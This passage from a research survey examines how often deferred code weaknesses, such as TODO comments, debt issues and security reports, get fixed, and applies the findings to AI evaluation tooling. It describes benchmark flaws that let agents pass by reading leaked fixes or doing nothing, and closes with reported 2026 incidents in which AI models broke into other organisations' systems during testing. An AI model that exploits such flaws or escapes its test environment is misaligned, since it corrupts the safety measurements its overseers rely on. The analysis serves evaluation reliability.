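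The doubtful cases are those where new code does the old code's job, such as a rewritten grading function that still counts timeouts as safe. Code that someone had moved and largely rewritten would also count as deleted, because the researchers' program treated a method as moved only if at least half of its deleted lines reappeared in the new place.

The overall result depends heavily on how one classifies these deletions. Developers removed about 60% of the comments in the five projects. If every change to the code eliminated the weakness but none of the deletions did, the weakness was gone for about 24% of all comments. If every deletion eliminated it too, the figure is 46%. None of these studies tested whether the replacement code had the same flaw.

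What happens to these findings probably depends on the kind of weakness. A memory error is in particular lines and has a fair chance of disappearing when those lines are changed or removed. A wrong idea of what counts as safe can survive those changes because the people who write the code still hold it, and it often affects other parts of the program. The lower figure is therefore the more cautious guide for findings about what a safety tool measures.

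### Comments that outlive the task, or wait for something else

Developers also make the opposite error, doing the work but leaving the TODO in place. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021) call such comments obsolete in *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, and give an example from ClusterFuzz, Google's system for finding bugs by fuzzing. A TODO marked a setting for removal once developers had finished reorganising the code. They removed the setting, but the comment stayed for more than a year, until the researchers reported it.

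Gao and colleagues trained a program to find TODO comments that remain after the task is done. It uses a code change, the developer's message and any nearby TODO to estimate whether the change completed the task. The training data came from more than 760,000 commits involving TODOs in popular Python and Java projects. The researchers reported 18 suspected obsolete TODOs to the projects, and developers confirmed and removed nine. This shows that obsolete comments exist in well-run projects, but not how common they are.

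A study that counts removed comments misses every repair whose obsolete comment was left in the code. These comments can also mislead developers, who may try to do the job again and break something, or may learn from a few stale TODOs to ignore the rest, including the timeout comment.

Other comments can't be acted on yet. A TODO in Gerrit marks some code for removal "when Guice fixes its issue 745" (Guice is a library Gerrit uses). Maipradit and colleagues call this on-hold debt, meaning that the work must wait for an event named in the comment, usually a bug fix, a date or a new version of other software. They found 293 such comments among 5,529 admissions of debt from 15 projects, or about 5%.

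An on-hold comment has a clear trigger, which most TODOs lack. But the trigger often occurs in another project, and nothing in the code alerts the developers when it does. Suppose the harness comment read "TODO: report timeouts separately once the model's interface returns an error code". The supplier could add the error code the following month, and the harness might go on counting timeouts as safe for years.

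Maipradit and colleagues built a classifier that identifies on-hold comments. Given one on-hold comment and one other, it ranks the on-hold one higher about 83% of the time, and it identifies 90% of the specific conditions correctly. Somebody still has to check whether the condition has been met, and an expiry date in the comment is one simple way to force that check.

### What became of 2,863 TODOs

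*What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happens to TODOs. Its dataset contains 2,863 TODOs from 53 popular Java projects, with histories running to December 2022, so the results describe code that people maintained largely without AI agents.

The researchers first sorted the TODOs by quality. About 60% named a task, and the rest only pointed out a problem or asked a question. A good task comment makes clear what to do, as in "Refactor this function to reduce its complexity". A good notice describes what is happening and why it needs attention. By these standards, 47% of the TODOs were of low quality. Many amounted to "fix me", and one read, in full, "TODO ewwww". The researchers also marked down comments that contained only a link to an issue, since the link may stop working.

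Quality is partly a matter of opinion. When ten experienced engineers sorted 50 of the comments themselves, they agreed with the researchers' labels 75.6% of the time. "TODO: handle timeouts" would probably count as low quality, because it leaves out how to handle them and the fact that the reported score is wrong. "TODO: leave timed-out runs out of the safe total; they inflate the score" would be better because it includes both.

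To trace what happened next, Wang and colleagues looked for later commits that deleted the same comment. Two of them then read each deletion and decided whether the developer had dealt with the task or was only tidying up. They call a TODO "resolved" if the developer had dealt with it. These are their results:

| Kind of TODO | Resolved, as a share of all TODOs | Not resolved, as a share of removed TODOs | Average days to resolution | Average commits to resolution |
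|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality task | 17.97% | 5.15% | 119.68 | 600.80 |
| High-quality notice | 10.91% | 8.47% | 77.43 | 447.61 |
| All high-quality | 15.67% | 5.93% | 98.56 | 524.21 |
| Low-quality task | 15.57% | 19.70% | 270.79 | 2,152.44 |
| Low-quality notice | 10.70% | 39.83% | 198.80 | 644.72 |
| All low-quality | 13.24% | 29.20% | 234.79 | 1,398.58 |
| All TODOs | 14.50% | 17.50% | 166.31 | 984.71 |

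The two percentage columns have different denominators, so a reader can't add them together. The 15.67% is a share of all 1,519 high-quality TODOs that developers wrote, including those still in the code. The 5.93% is a share of only the high-quality TODOs that they later removed. Working back from the percentages gives the approximate number of comments in each group:

| Outcome | High quality | Low quality | Total |
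|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, task dealt with | 238 | 177 | 415 |
| Removed, task not dealt with | 15 | 73 | 88 |
| No removal found | 1,266 | 1,094 | 2,360 |
| Total | 1,519 | 1,344 | 2,863 |

Developers removed about 19% of the low-quality TODOs and 17% of the high-quality ones. They deleted many of the vague ones without doing the work, so it would be wrong to conclude from the removal rates alone that vague comments did slightly better.

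Wang and colleagues write that developers are more inclined to resolve high-quality TODOs, but their evidence for this is weak. The difference in resolution rates, 15.67% versus 13.24%, was not statistically significant. They did find significant differences in how often developers removed a comment without addressing it and in how long resolved comments took. High-quality comments therefore seem less likely to be removed unaddressed and may be resolved sooner, but they may not be more likely to be resolved.

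The average times need correcting slightly because the 98.56-day figure is the midpoint between the averages for tasks and notices, although developers resolved more than three times as many high-quality tasks as notices. Weighting by those numbers gives about 110 days for high-quality TODOs and 242 for low-quality ones. Both averages exclude TODOs that were still unresolved when the study ended. Easy jobs are also easier to describe clearly, which may explain some of the difference.

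### Why 14.5% is a lower bound, and how far off it may be

Wang and colleagues counted a removal only if the deleted comment had exactly the same text as the original and was in a file with the same name. If someone renamed the file or corrected a spelling mistake in the TODO before fixing the flaw, the fix wasn't counted. The count also leaves out tasks that developers completed without deleting the comment and repairs made after December 2022. Including all of these would raise the share of TODOs that developers eventually dealt with. Mistakes in the hand check could have made that share too high or too low.

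Wang and colleagues judged that 83% of the removals they found had dealt with the task, which also seems to clash with the 42% that Maipradit and colleagues reported. The definitions may differ, since deleting code can count as completing a TODO that asks for a workaround to be removed. The strict matching used by Wang and colleagues could explain more of the gap. Comments are especially likely to vanish by accident when a team reorganises its files, which is also when an exact match on the file name fails. If this explains the gap, most of the removals that Wang and colleagues missed were not repairs.

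The two sets of results are much closer as shares of all comments. In the five projects that Maipradit and colleagues sampled, developers removed about 60% of the comments, and about 38% of the recorded removals of genuine debt came with a fix, so they fixed roughly 23% of the flaws. Wang and colleagues' corresponding figure is 14.5%. The projects and observation periods differ, and the 23% combines two separate counts, but a range of about 15% to 25% fits both.

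These figures exclude weaknesses that happened to disappear when someone deleted the code, and they are a poor measure of how quickly flaws get fixed, because the observation periods vary so much. They suggest that most flaws left in a comment won't be deliberately fixed within the few years that such studies cover. Half of the developers Cassee and Di Penta surveyed thought it better to discuss this kind of debt in an issue tracker, where rewriting the code can't erase the record.

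## What happens to findings moved to an issue tracker, and does a security label help?

In two large projects, developers dealt with about 72% of the technical debt they had discussed in issues they later closed, a figure that excludes issues still open. In the best data on security issues, which includes open ones, between 46% and 62% were fixed. A security label alone doesn't seem to speed up repairs much, but a high severity rating probably does.

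### A median of one day and a mean of five weeks

Li, Soliman and Avgeriou (2020), in *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers*, read 500 issues from Hadoop, which stores and processes very large datasets, and Camel, which passes data between programs. They found 152 admissions of technical debt in 117 of the issues, and developers had repaid 109 of the 152 (72%). The median repayment took 25 hours, but the mean was 872 hours, or 36 days.

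A gap that wide means a minority of very slow repairs accounts for most of the waiting. Developers repaid 67% of the 109 items within 100 hours. Even if each of those had taken the full 100 hours, the other 36 items must have taken more than three months on average. A team that planned around the median would greatly underestimate the repair time for a third of its debt.

The speed also depended on who did the work. Combining the averages for the two projects gives these figures:

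| Who repaid the debt | Items | Average time | Share of all waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer who created it | 48 | 6 days | 7% |
| The developer who pointed it out | 52 | 42 days | 55% |
| Somebody else | 9 | 166 days | 38% |

The group has only nine items, and the differences in Camel were not statistically significant. The pattern is still plausible, because someone new to the problem has to understand it first.

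These results are weaker evidence about deferred findings than they seem, because Hadoop and Camel developers reviewed patches inside the issue and noticed 70 of the 152 items during that review. If the patch's author then fixed the weakness in the next version, it never reached the shared code. Many of the quick repayments are probably ordinary review fixes like this, which would explain the median of about a day. Li, Soliman and Avgeriou don't give a separate repayment rate for the other 82 items. If developers repaid all 70 items noticed in review, they repaid only 39 of the other 82, or 48%.

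The researchers also excluded all open issues and any whose fix they couldn't link to a commit, which removed 60% of Hadoop's issues. The 72% is therefore the share of debt repaid in closed issues, and the repayment times cover only the repaid items. The other 43 items were still unpaid when their issues were closed.

Only four of the 152 items were known defects, the type closest to the harness finding. In one, a Camel developer called fixing an older version "low priority" and encouraged users to upgrade.

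### Why trackers look so much faster than comments

In Hadoop, the median time to fix technical debt was 2 days when it was recorded in the issue tracker and 159 days when it was recorded in code comments. In Camel, the medians were 0.9 and 18 days. Li, Soliman and Avgeriou therefore advise developers to put urgent debt in the tracker. The advice is sensible, but moving a TODO to the tracker wouldn't necessarily get it fixed that much sooner, because the tracker times include fixes made during review and developers choose which findings go where.

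In *Comments or Issues*, Xavier, Montandon and Valente (2024) surveyed 59 developers, nearly all of whom had recently recorded technical debt in both code comments and issues. Fourteen recommended comments for low-priority debt, and ten recommended issues for high-priority debt. One wanted an issue for "any tech debt which absolutely needs to be fixed". Trackers thus receive more of the findings that someone already meant to fix. They also receive more of the difficult ones, since 18 developers preferred an issue when the debt needs discussion and 15 when it affects several parts of the code. The first tendency would raise the fix rate for tracked findings and the second would lower it, but nobody has measured which is stronger.

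Debt issues take longer to close than other issues in the same tracker. *Beyond the Code* examined 286 closed debt issues from five projects, mostly the code editor VS Code and the code-hosting platform GitLab. Developers took a median of 16.7 days to close them, compared with 4.0 days for all issues. The repairs were no larger, at a median of 18 changed lines versus 20. Line count is a crude measure of difficulty, and the debt issues did attract more comments, but most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for someone to start.

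The researchers had started with 406 closed issues labeled as debt and discarded 120 (30%), mainly because the issue was a duplicate, contained only discussion, had been ignored, or showed no clear sign that anyone had repaid a debt. Some of the duplicates may have led to a repair under another entry, but the 30% is close to the 28% of debt that stayed unpaid in the closed issues from Hadoop and Camel. Only about 70% of closed debt issues seem to have led to a repair.

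The finding that 29% of debt issues had a matching code comment is also uncertain, and the true share could be higher or lower. It covers only the 167 issues with a linked pull request. A program searched the lines deleted by each repair for comments that looked like admissions of debt, and found some in 48 cases. A few of the published matches are doubtful, such as an instruction to move certain projects before an upgrade. The search would also miss any comment that developers forgot to delete.

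### How an issue gets abandoned

If the reviewer of the harness opens an issue titled "Timed-out runs count as safe" and everyone agrees it needs fixing, the issue can still go unfixed without anyone deciding to drop it.

Problems often start when an issue has no owner, and GitHub lets people open issues without assigning them to anyone. Bühlmann and Ghafari (2021) collected 3,493 security issues from 182 Java projects for *How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?* and found that 51% had no assignee. The rest were first assigned an average of 51 days after they were opened.

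A developer who can't fix a bug may also "toss" it to someone else, according to *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017). Each new owner has to learn the problem, and the reviewer who understood it may have moved to other work.

Bühlmann and Ghafari found that fewer people join the discussion of a security issue once it has been open for half a year. Pull requests can stall in a similar way. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 14,234 stalled pull requests and found that common reasons included missing replies, delayed feedback, unclear follow-up and technical obstacles such as failing checks.

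Finally, a program called a stale bot may close the issue. It marks items with no recent activity as stale, posts a warning, and closes them if nobody responds. With the default settings that Rahman and colleagues describe, it waits 60 days before the warning and another 7 before closing. If the team opened the timeout issue on 1 March and forgot it, the bot would mark it on 30 April and close it on 7 May. The harness would still count timeouts as safe, but the problem would no longer appear in the list of open issues.

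Some projects also stop tracking debt altogether. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects*, searched all of GitHub and found 3,598 repositories with issues labelled as technical debt. About a third had stopped managing debt, and only 8% managed it consistently. In 69% of the 3,598 repositories, a single developer had identified all the debt issues, so the practice could easily end when that person left.

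In some trackers, "resolved" covers bugs that developers fixed as well as reports they judged invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. It can also cover "wontfix", which *Categorizing Bugs with Social Networks* (2013) defines as a valid, reproducible bug that developers won't fix because they lack the resources or consider it a low priority. A "wontfix" label at least shows that someone decided not to fix a deferred finding, which closure by a bot for lack of replies does not.

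*Software issues report for bug fixing process* (2023), a study of machine-learning libraries, separates these cases by counting closed issues with a stale label as unresolved and open issues with that label as abandoned. The study acknowledges that this rule will misclassify some issues, but the rule is better than counting every closure as a repair.

### What stale bots have done to pull requests

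*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) followed 20 large projects for a year before and a year after they adopted a stale bot. The bot's settings varied widely. Solana, a blockchain project, had it mark a pull request as stale after 15 days and close it 7 days later. Nixpkgs, a package collection, waited 180 days and never let the bot close anything.

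To estimate the bot's effect, the researchers extended each project's earlier trend and compared it with what happened. In the first month, projects closed 15% more pull requests than expected from that trend, as the bot cleared out old ones. By the end of the year, they had closed 10% fewer overall and merged 24% fewer, and they had 14% fewer active contributors each month. However, pull requests that eventually merged got their first review 21% sooner. The number of comments per pull request didn't change, so the warnings don't seem to have restarted many discussions.

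There was no comparison group of projects without a bot, so other changes around the same time may explain part of these results. The results also concern pull requests rather than issues. If a bot closes an abandoned issue about code that has already merged, the weakness stays in the shared code, whereas closing an abandoned pull request keeps the unfinished code out.

Many teams seem to know this. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which projects usually exempted bug reports from the bot. Under such a rule, the bot would not close the harness issue if someone had labelled it a bug, but it might if the label was "technical debt" or "improvement".

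### Bugs that wait for years

Some bugs go unfixed even when an automated tool keeps reporting them. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found no verified fix for 5,148 of 23,907 publicly visible bugs (22%). Developers may have fixed some of these later, and they may have had good reason to ignore others.

The unfixed share was 86% for flaky bugs, which appear only on some runs. Without them, the overall share falls to about 12%. Developers were also less likely to fix timeouts and out-of-memory errors. The study suggests that such bugs do less harm and take more effort to reproduce. A weakness that a reviewer finds by reading the code may also be hard to reproduce if nobody has written a test that shows it.

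The more recent *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) traced 6,946 fixed bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An automatic testing system called syzbot had reported them. The median time from the first crash to the recorded fix was 35 days and the mean was 138. Thirteen percent of the bugs took more than a year to fix, and the slowest took seven and a half years. These figures exclude 364 reports that were still open, so the real delays are longer.

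The typical repair changed five lines in one file. For bugs with a full record, an average of 51% of the delay passed before anyone posted a patch. Revising the patch took 4%, and the remaining time before the merge, mostly review, took 11%. About 35% came after the merge, while syzbot confirmed that the bug was gone, so the reported times overstate how long the flaw stayed in the code.

The yearly median wait has stayed between 15 and 25 days since 2019, even though tools for finding bugs have improved. Bai and colleagues warn that large numbers of machine-written patches could add to maintainers' workload.

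The reviewer has already located the cause of a deferred finding, while a kernel crash still has to be diagnosed. That diagnosis probably takes up much of the delay before the first patch. Hangs, for instance, took a median of 111 days, and their symptoms often appear far from the faulty code. But syzbot keeps a public list of crashes and checks whether each one has stopped. No comparable system monitors the timeout issue unless the team writes a test for it.

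### Do security issues fare better?

Bühlmann and Ghafari provide the most direct comparison. Their 182 projects had 249,043 issues, and they counted an issue as a security issue if it had a label containing the word "security". They recorded whether developers had accepted it, rejected it, or left it pending in April 2020. "Accepted" nearly means "fixed" here, since the researchers could identify the code change that fixed 150 of the 154 accepted issues they read.

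| Outcome | Had an assignee | No assignee | All security issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,069 (63%) | 529 (29%) | 1,598 (46%) |
| Pending | 316 (19%) | 650 (36%) | 966 (28%) |
| Rejected | 313 (18%) | 616 (34%) | 929 (27%) |
| Total | 1,698 | 1,795 | 3,493 |

Developers had accepted 46% of all the security issues. If every rejected issue was a false alarm, they had fixed 62% of the real ones. The fix rate for real weaknesses is therefore between 46% and 62%, depending on how many of the rejected issues described a real problem. Some of the pending issues were recent, but their average age was 626 days, so many of them had stalled.

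Issues with an assignee were about twice as likely to end in acceptance as those without one, though they took about as long to conclude. Naming an owner may well help, but in 63% of the assigned issues a developer had volunteered, and in those cases the assignment may only reflect a decision already made to do the work. Assigning the harness issue to a reluctant colleague might achieve much less.

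Projects did not clearly conclude security issues faster than other issues. The median time was 15.3 days for security issues and 8.1 days for others, but the mean was slightly lower for security issues, at 110 days compared with 117. Security issues took longer on average in 94 of the 182 projects. These times include rejected issues and exclude pending ones.

Security issues may be harder to resolve, in which case the label could be helping even if they aren't resolved faster than ordinary issues. Security issues also depend on few people. In the median project, three developers had taken part in any security discussion, compared with 63 in other discussions.

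Bühlmann and Ghafari report that developers have become faster at closing security issues over the years. Part of this trend is probably an illusion, because an issue opened in early 2019 could count as closed only if developers closed it within about 15 months, whereas one opened in 2014 could take six years and still count.

They found no sign that reminders speed up the work, though people tend to post reminders on issues that are already stuck. Issues with a suggested fix did no better either. In code review, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found that problems were fixed much more often when the reviewer proposed a solution, possibly because a pull request's author is already editing the code and can apply the suggestion at once, while someone still has to take on an issue.

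Other studies found that developers resolved vulnerabilities more quickly than other defects. Bühlmann and Ghafari cite work by Morrison and colleagues that found this in three open-source projects, and *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (2018) found the same in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The Debian study's survival analysis included vulnerabilities that were still open.

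Repairs in Debian depended heavily on severity. Developers fixed half of the high-severity vulnerabilities within 2.1 months, half of the medium-severity ones within 2.4 months, and half of the low-severity ones within 27 months. They fixed only 0.5% of those rated "unimportant". Severity ratings like these distinguish fast repairs from slow ones far better than a plain security label does, although serious vulnerabilities would presumably get more attention even without a rating.

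Someone may rate a serious weakness as minor. About a quarter of the kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues studied looked harmless in the report, for example because the kernel had only printed a warning. In 11% of those cases, the fix changed code that protects memory from corruption. The timeout flaw could easily get a low rating too. It doesn't cause a crash or let an attacker into the system, so a team using an ordinary security scale might not label it a security issue at all.

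Even vulnerabilities that everyone takes seriously can stay open for a long time. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) reports a median fix time of about 87 days in both Hadoop and the web server httpd, and the slowest httpd fix took 1,842 days (just over five years). The median for Hadoop's debt items was 2 days. Hadoop's developers surely don't consider vulnerabilities less urgent than untidy code, so the difference is another sign that the debt figure mostly reflects quick fixes during review.

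*Fixing Outside the Box* (2025) found a similar split between quick and slow in a more recent dataset of security issues, with 31% closed within a day and about 30% open for more than a month. Some of the quick closures may not have fixed anything. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) sampled 250 security bug reports and found that 130 only discussed the bug, while the other 120 led to a code change or a library upgrade.

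### The risk of writing a weakness down

Attackers can read issues in a public tracker. In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) searched 8,812 admissions of technical debt for security terms, read the 546 matches and judged that 201 pointed to a security weakness. Of these, 123 were in issues, 33 in commit messages, 29 in code comments and 16 in pull requests.

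That is 3.8% of the admissions in issues and 0.7% of those in comments. Developers may take more serious problems to the tracker, which would explain the difference. But a passage from an issue may also be longer than a comment, which would give a keyword search more text to match.

Some of the 201 would help an attacker more than others. An attacker who reads "TODO: Validate port as numeric" learns which check is missing and where. Another 69 were too vague for the researchers to match to a particular kind of weakness.

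Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also surveyed 222 developers with experience of open-source projects. Almost 90% had written such pointers, and half tended to agree that the practice can create risks. When asked an open question about those risks, 131 mentioned that attackers could exploit the information. One developer called the pointers "a roadmap for exploiting vulnerabilities". The survey measured opinions, and the study doesn't report any attack that began with a TODO or an issue.

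The most common reason developers gave in their own words for writing the pointers anyway was to help colleagues find and fix weak code. Ten used the pointers as reminders to themselves, and one expected to forget a problem within months without a note.

A team can reduce the risk by keeping the details private. Bühlmann and Ghafari found two public issues in which the reporter withheld the vulnerability and asked for an email address instead. When the details are private, though, fewer people can fix the problem or notice that nobody has. A team faces the same choice with the harness, because anyone who wants a better score could learn how to get one from a public note that timeouts count as safe.

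Deleting the note would be a poor way to protect the code, because a later scan may not find the weakness it describes. In *Reading Between the Code Lines*, Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues (2026) examined 135 code comments that described security weaknesses and ran three static analysis tools, which inspect code without executing it, on the functions concerned. The tools flagged 114 of the 135 cases, but the types of weakness they reported overlapped with those in the comments by only 6.4%. The comments the tools missed often described problems that depend on how the program runs, such as race conditions.

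## Is AI safety tooling better or worse at clearing known weaknesses?

Nobody seems to have published a resolution rate for AI safety tooling. The closest evidence covers software built around large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers of that software removed about half of the comments in which they admitted a flaw, a slightly smaller share than in other software. Individual cases from 2025 and 2026 are less reassuring. Several known flaws in AI benchmarks went unfixed for months while the benchmarks kept producing believable scores.

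### Debt comments in LLM software

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 LLM repositories with 159 older machine learning (ML) repositories and 159 non-ML repositories. It used a classifier to search the projects' full histories for comments that admit technical debt, and recorded when developers added and removed each one.

| | LLM | ML | Other |
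|---|---|---|---|
| Debt comments detected | 91,046 | 29,384 | 14,805 |
| Share removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Median survival | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Files with a debt comment | 38,417 | 11,060 | 10,359 |
| Files that lost their first debt comment | 1,628 (4.2%) | 311 (2.8%) | 432 (4.2%) |

LLM projects removed the smallest share of comments, but they are also the youngest. The sampled repositories date from after November 2022, so developers had at most about three years to remove anything. Median survival times are a fairer comparison because they account for comments that were still open. By that measure, comments in LLM software disappear sooner than in ordinary software but later than in ML software.

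None of this is specific to safety tooling. The researchers classed 101 of the LLM repositories as infrastructure or tools and tagged some as evaluation or testing software, but they give no separate removal rate for those. As in ordinary software, developers may also remove a comment without fixing the flaw it describes.

### Are the first comments really permanent?

The most striking result is in the last row of the table. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that the first shortcut in a file is nearly permanent, and they advise teams to review new files more strictly. If they are right and the timeout TODO was the first such comment in its file, it has little chance of being removed from the harness.

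The figures don't fit together, though. The LLM repositories had 38,417 first comments, which leaves 52,629 later ones. Developers removed 49.1% of all the comments, or about 44,700, including only 1,628 first comments. They must therefore have removed about 43,100 of the later comments, or 82%. It is hard to see why developers would be about twenty times as likely to remove a later comment as the first one in the same file.

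The figures for the repositories without machine learning contradict each other. Developers there removed about 8,260 of 14,805 comments, including 432 (4.2%) of the 10,359 first ones. That leaves about 7,830 removals among only 4,446 later comments, or 176%. Counting additions and removals together in the 14,805 wouldn't explain this, because there would then be fewer comments than files containing one. Most likely, the program matched comments differently in the two analyses. Until someone checks, the 4.2% removal rate is poor evidence that early shortcuts are permanent.

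The overall removal rate is also uncertain. If developers removed 49.1% of 91,046 comments, about 46,300 should remain, but a separate count of the current LLM code found only 19,875, which would imply a removal rate of 78%. Some of the gap may arise because the separate count covers only unique comments.

The classifier also flagged many comments wrongly. Of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers read in the current LLM code, 166 (44%) admitted no debt. The removal rates include such false positives. Suppose 44% of all flagged comments were false positives. The same overall removal rate could then mean that developers removed 56% of the real admissions and 40% of the false positives, or only 41% of the real admissions and 60% of the false positives. Differences of a few percentage points between the three kinds of software therefore mean very little.

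### Do machine learning projects clean up faster?

*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) suggests that ML projects remove admitted technical debt faster than other software projects. It compared 318 ML projects with 318 others. The median comment admitting debt was removed after 1.1 years in the ML projects and 4.1 years in the others. These comments were also more common in the ML projects, where they made up 1.87% of all comments, compared with 0.93% in the others.

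But their survival curves put the chance that a comment is still there after two years at 89% in ML projects and 94% in the others. If 89% of comments last two years, half can't be gone after 1.1 years. The medians probably leave out comments that nobody had removed. The medians are also very close to the median lifetimes of the projects, 1.15 and 4.16 years, and a comment can't be removed after a project's history has ended. So the ML teams may not have removed comments much faster.

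Much of the removal was also incidental. In 52% of the ML cases, the comment disappeared when someone deleted the whole file. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that developers were clearing out old experiments. In their model, the comments that lasted longest tended to arrive in large changes across many files, and to be in simpler files than the comments that were removed quickly. This may be because developers consider debt in simple files harmless. A short grading function could easily be neglected for the same reason.

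Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison with a sample of the same ML projects and again found a median of about 1.1 years. The median for their new set of ordinary projects was 2.1 years, so ML software's advantage shrank from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

Two other studies show what developers put off but give no removal rate. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) found 6,042 debt comments in files that use LLM services, or 1.77% of the comments examined. In a sample of 998, the largest LLM-specific group (66 comments) concerned prompts, the instructions a program sends to a model. A few of the published examples affect evaluation directly. One developer wanted to change how the code picked its examples because it "might e.g. only evaluate on CoT realized examples" (CoT is chain of thought, a way of prompting a model to reason in steps). This is a known measurement flaw, recorded in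 the same way as the timeout flaw.

*A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Recupito, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) traced 185 comments in 40 deep-learning projects back to their origins. All 185 were still in the code, so the study can show how old those comments are but not how many similar ones developers had already removed.

### Why a small share of the debt can still matter

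Selvanayagam and colleagues also sorted a sample of debt comments by stage of LLM development. Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30%, pretraining for 23% and data preparation for 10%. Evaluation accounted for 8%, and alignment, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend, for 4%. Most of the rest were in shared code. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar pattern, with only 15 of 370 comments in code that validates a model.

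These percentages are shares of comments, so they depend on how much code each stage has. If 4,000 of a project's 100,000 lines are evaluation code, and they contain 8 of its 100 debt comments, the evaluation code has 2 debt comments per 1,000 lines, about twice the rate in the rest of the project. Neither study reports the number of lines at each stage, so the true rate for evaluation code could be higher or lower than average.

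The 8% is also based on few comments, perhaps 11 to 17 after excluding false positives. The sample came from comments still in the code, so the low share could mean that developers write few such comments in evaluation code or that they clear them quickly. Some safety tooling, such as software that monitors a live model, would presumably count as deployment and monitoring instead, the stage with the most debt.

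Selvanayagam and colleagues call debt in evaluation and alignment code "generally less critical" and advise teams to deal with deployment first. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep a service running, because an evaluation script can fail without taking a product offline, and a developer can change it without having to change much other code.

The script's timeout flaw makes its output a bad guide to whether a model is safe. In a blog post quoted in the forum thread *I'd like to report a terrible academic crime*, OpenAI said that it used SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, as one of several evaluations for tracking a risk category called Model Autonomy, and that such tracking depends on being able to trust the results. The timeout flaw could lead a team to release a model because of an inflated score.

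### Flaws that people knew about

SWE-bench gives an AI agent a real problem from a software project and runs tests to check the agent's repair, but the copy of the project that the agent received also contained later changes, including the correct fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a public GitHub issue from 2025 that reported the leak. Another issue that year reported the same kind of leak in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's intended successor, and a third reported it again in 2026.

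Also in 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the original, partly because scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro for the time being, although someone had already reported a leak in it. The revised version of October 2026 came at least nine months after the first report of that leak and removes the later changes from the project's history. There may have been partial fixes in between.

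*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two AI models, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating to some degree, through leaked history or web searches for the answers. The models' developers patched their own copies and sent fixes to the official projects. This protected their own results immediately, but the official versions remained flawed until the maintainers accepted the fixes.

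TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents on tasks such as changing a flight reservation, has a different weakness. An agent can pass some of its tasks by doing nothing, because they require no change to the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pointed this out in July 2025. In November 2026, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the version behind a well-known public leaderboard and found that it still scored these tasks the same way. The maintainers may consider this an acceptable simplification, which would make it an accepted risk rather than a deferred finding.

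The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks AI agents by accuracy and cost. Its logs record some calls to a model twice. Somebody on the project knew this, because the HAL paper mentions removing redundant calls before analyzing the logs, but the program that calculated costs still counted both copies. Liu found that this had exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. One run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98.

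This case resembles a deferred finding in that knowing about a flaw in one part of the project didn't lead to a repair in another. Liu suggests that this happens when different people write the components at different times.

Liu reported the double counting and two other errors to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks they had confirmed all three and put warnings on the leaderboard, but by 3 November they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived results. Liu had also opened issues about TAU-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. The maintainers had not replied to either by that date, and a volunteer's fix for one of the τ²-bench errors was still waiting to be merged. That error lowers the scores of four sets of results by 59 to 82 points when they are regraded.

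A flaw can also be harmless when a reviewer accepts it and cause trouble later. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading function resets a database to work out the correct answer and never restores it. The benchmark's own agent uses the first score and never looks at the database again, so a reviewer of the original function could truthfully have said that the flaw caused no problems. But the researchers' harness graded each run a second time, after the session had ended, and so compared the correct answer with itself.

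All of these cases became public because someone investigated and published the results, so they can't show how common such flaws are or what share gets fixed. They come from benchmarks and grading programs, and no similar public record seems to exist for guardrail libraries, which developers use to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

### Did anyone know before agents left their test environments?

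In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest was from April.

Anthropic says nobody had noticed the weakness. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the AI security company that worked with it on the review, knew about the problem until extra monitoring revealed it. If so, these incidents don't involve a deferred finding.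 Chan doesn't mention whether anyone at OpenAI had noted a weakness before its incident.

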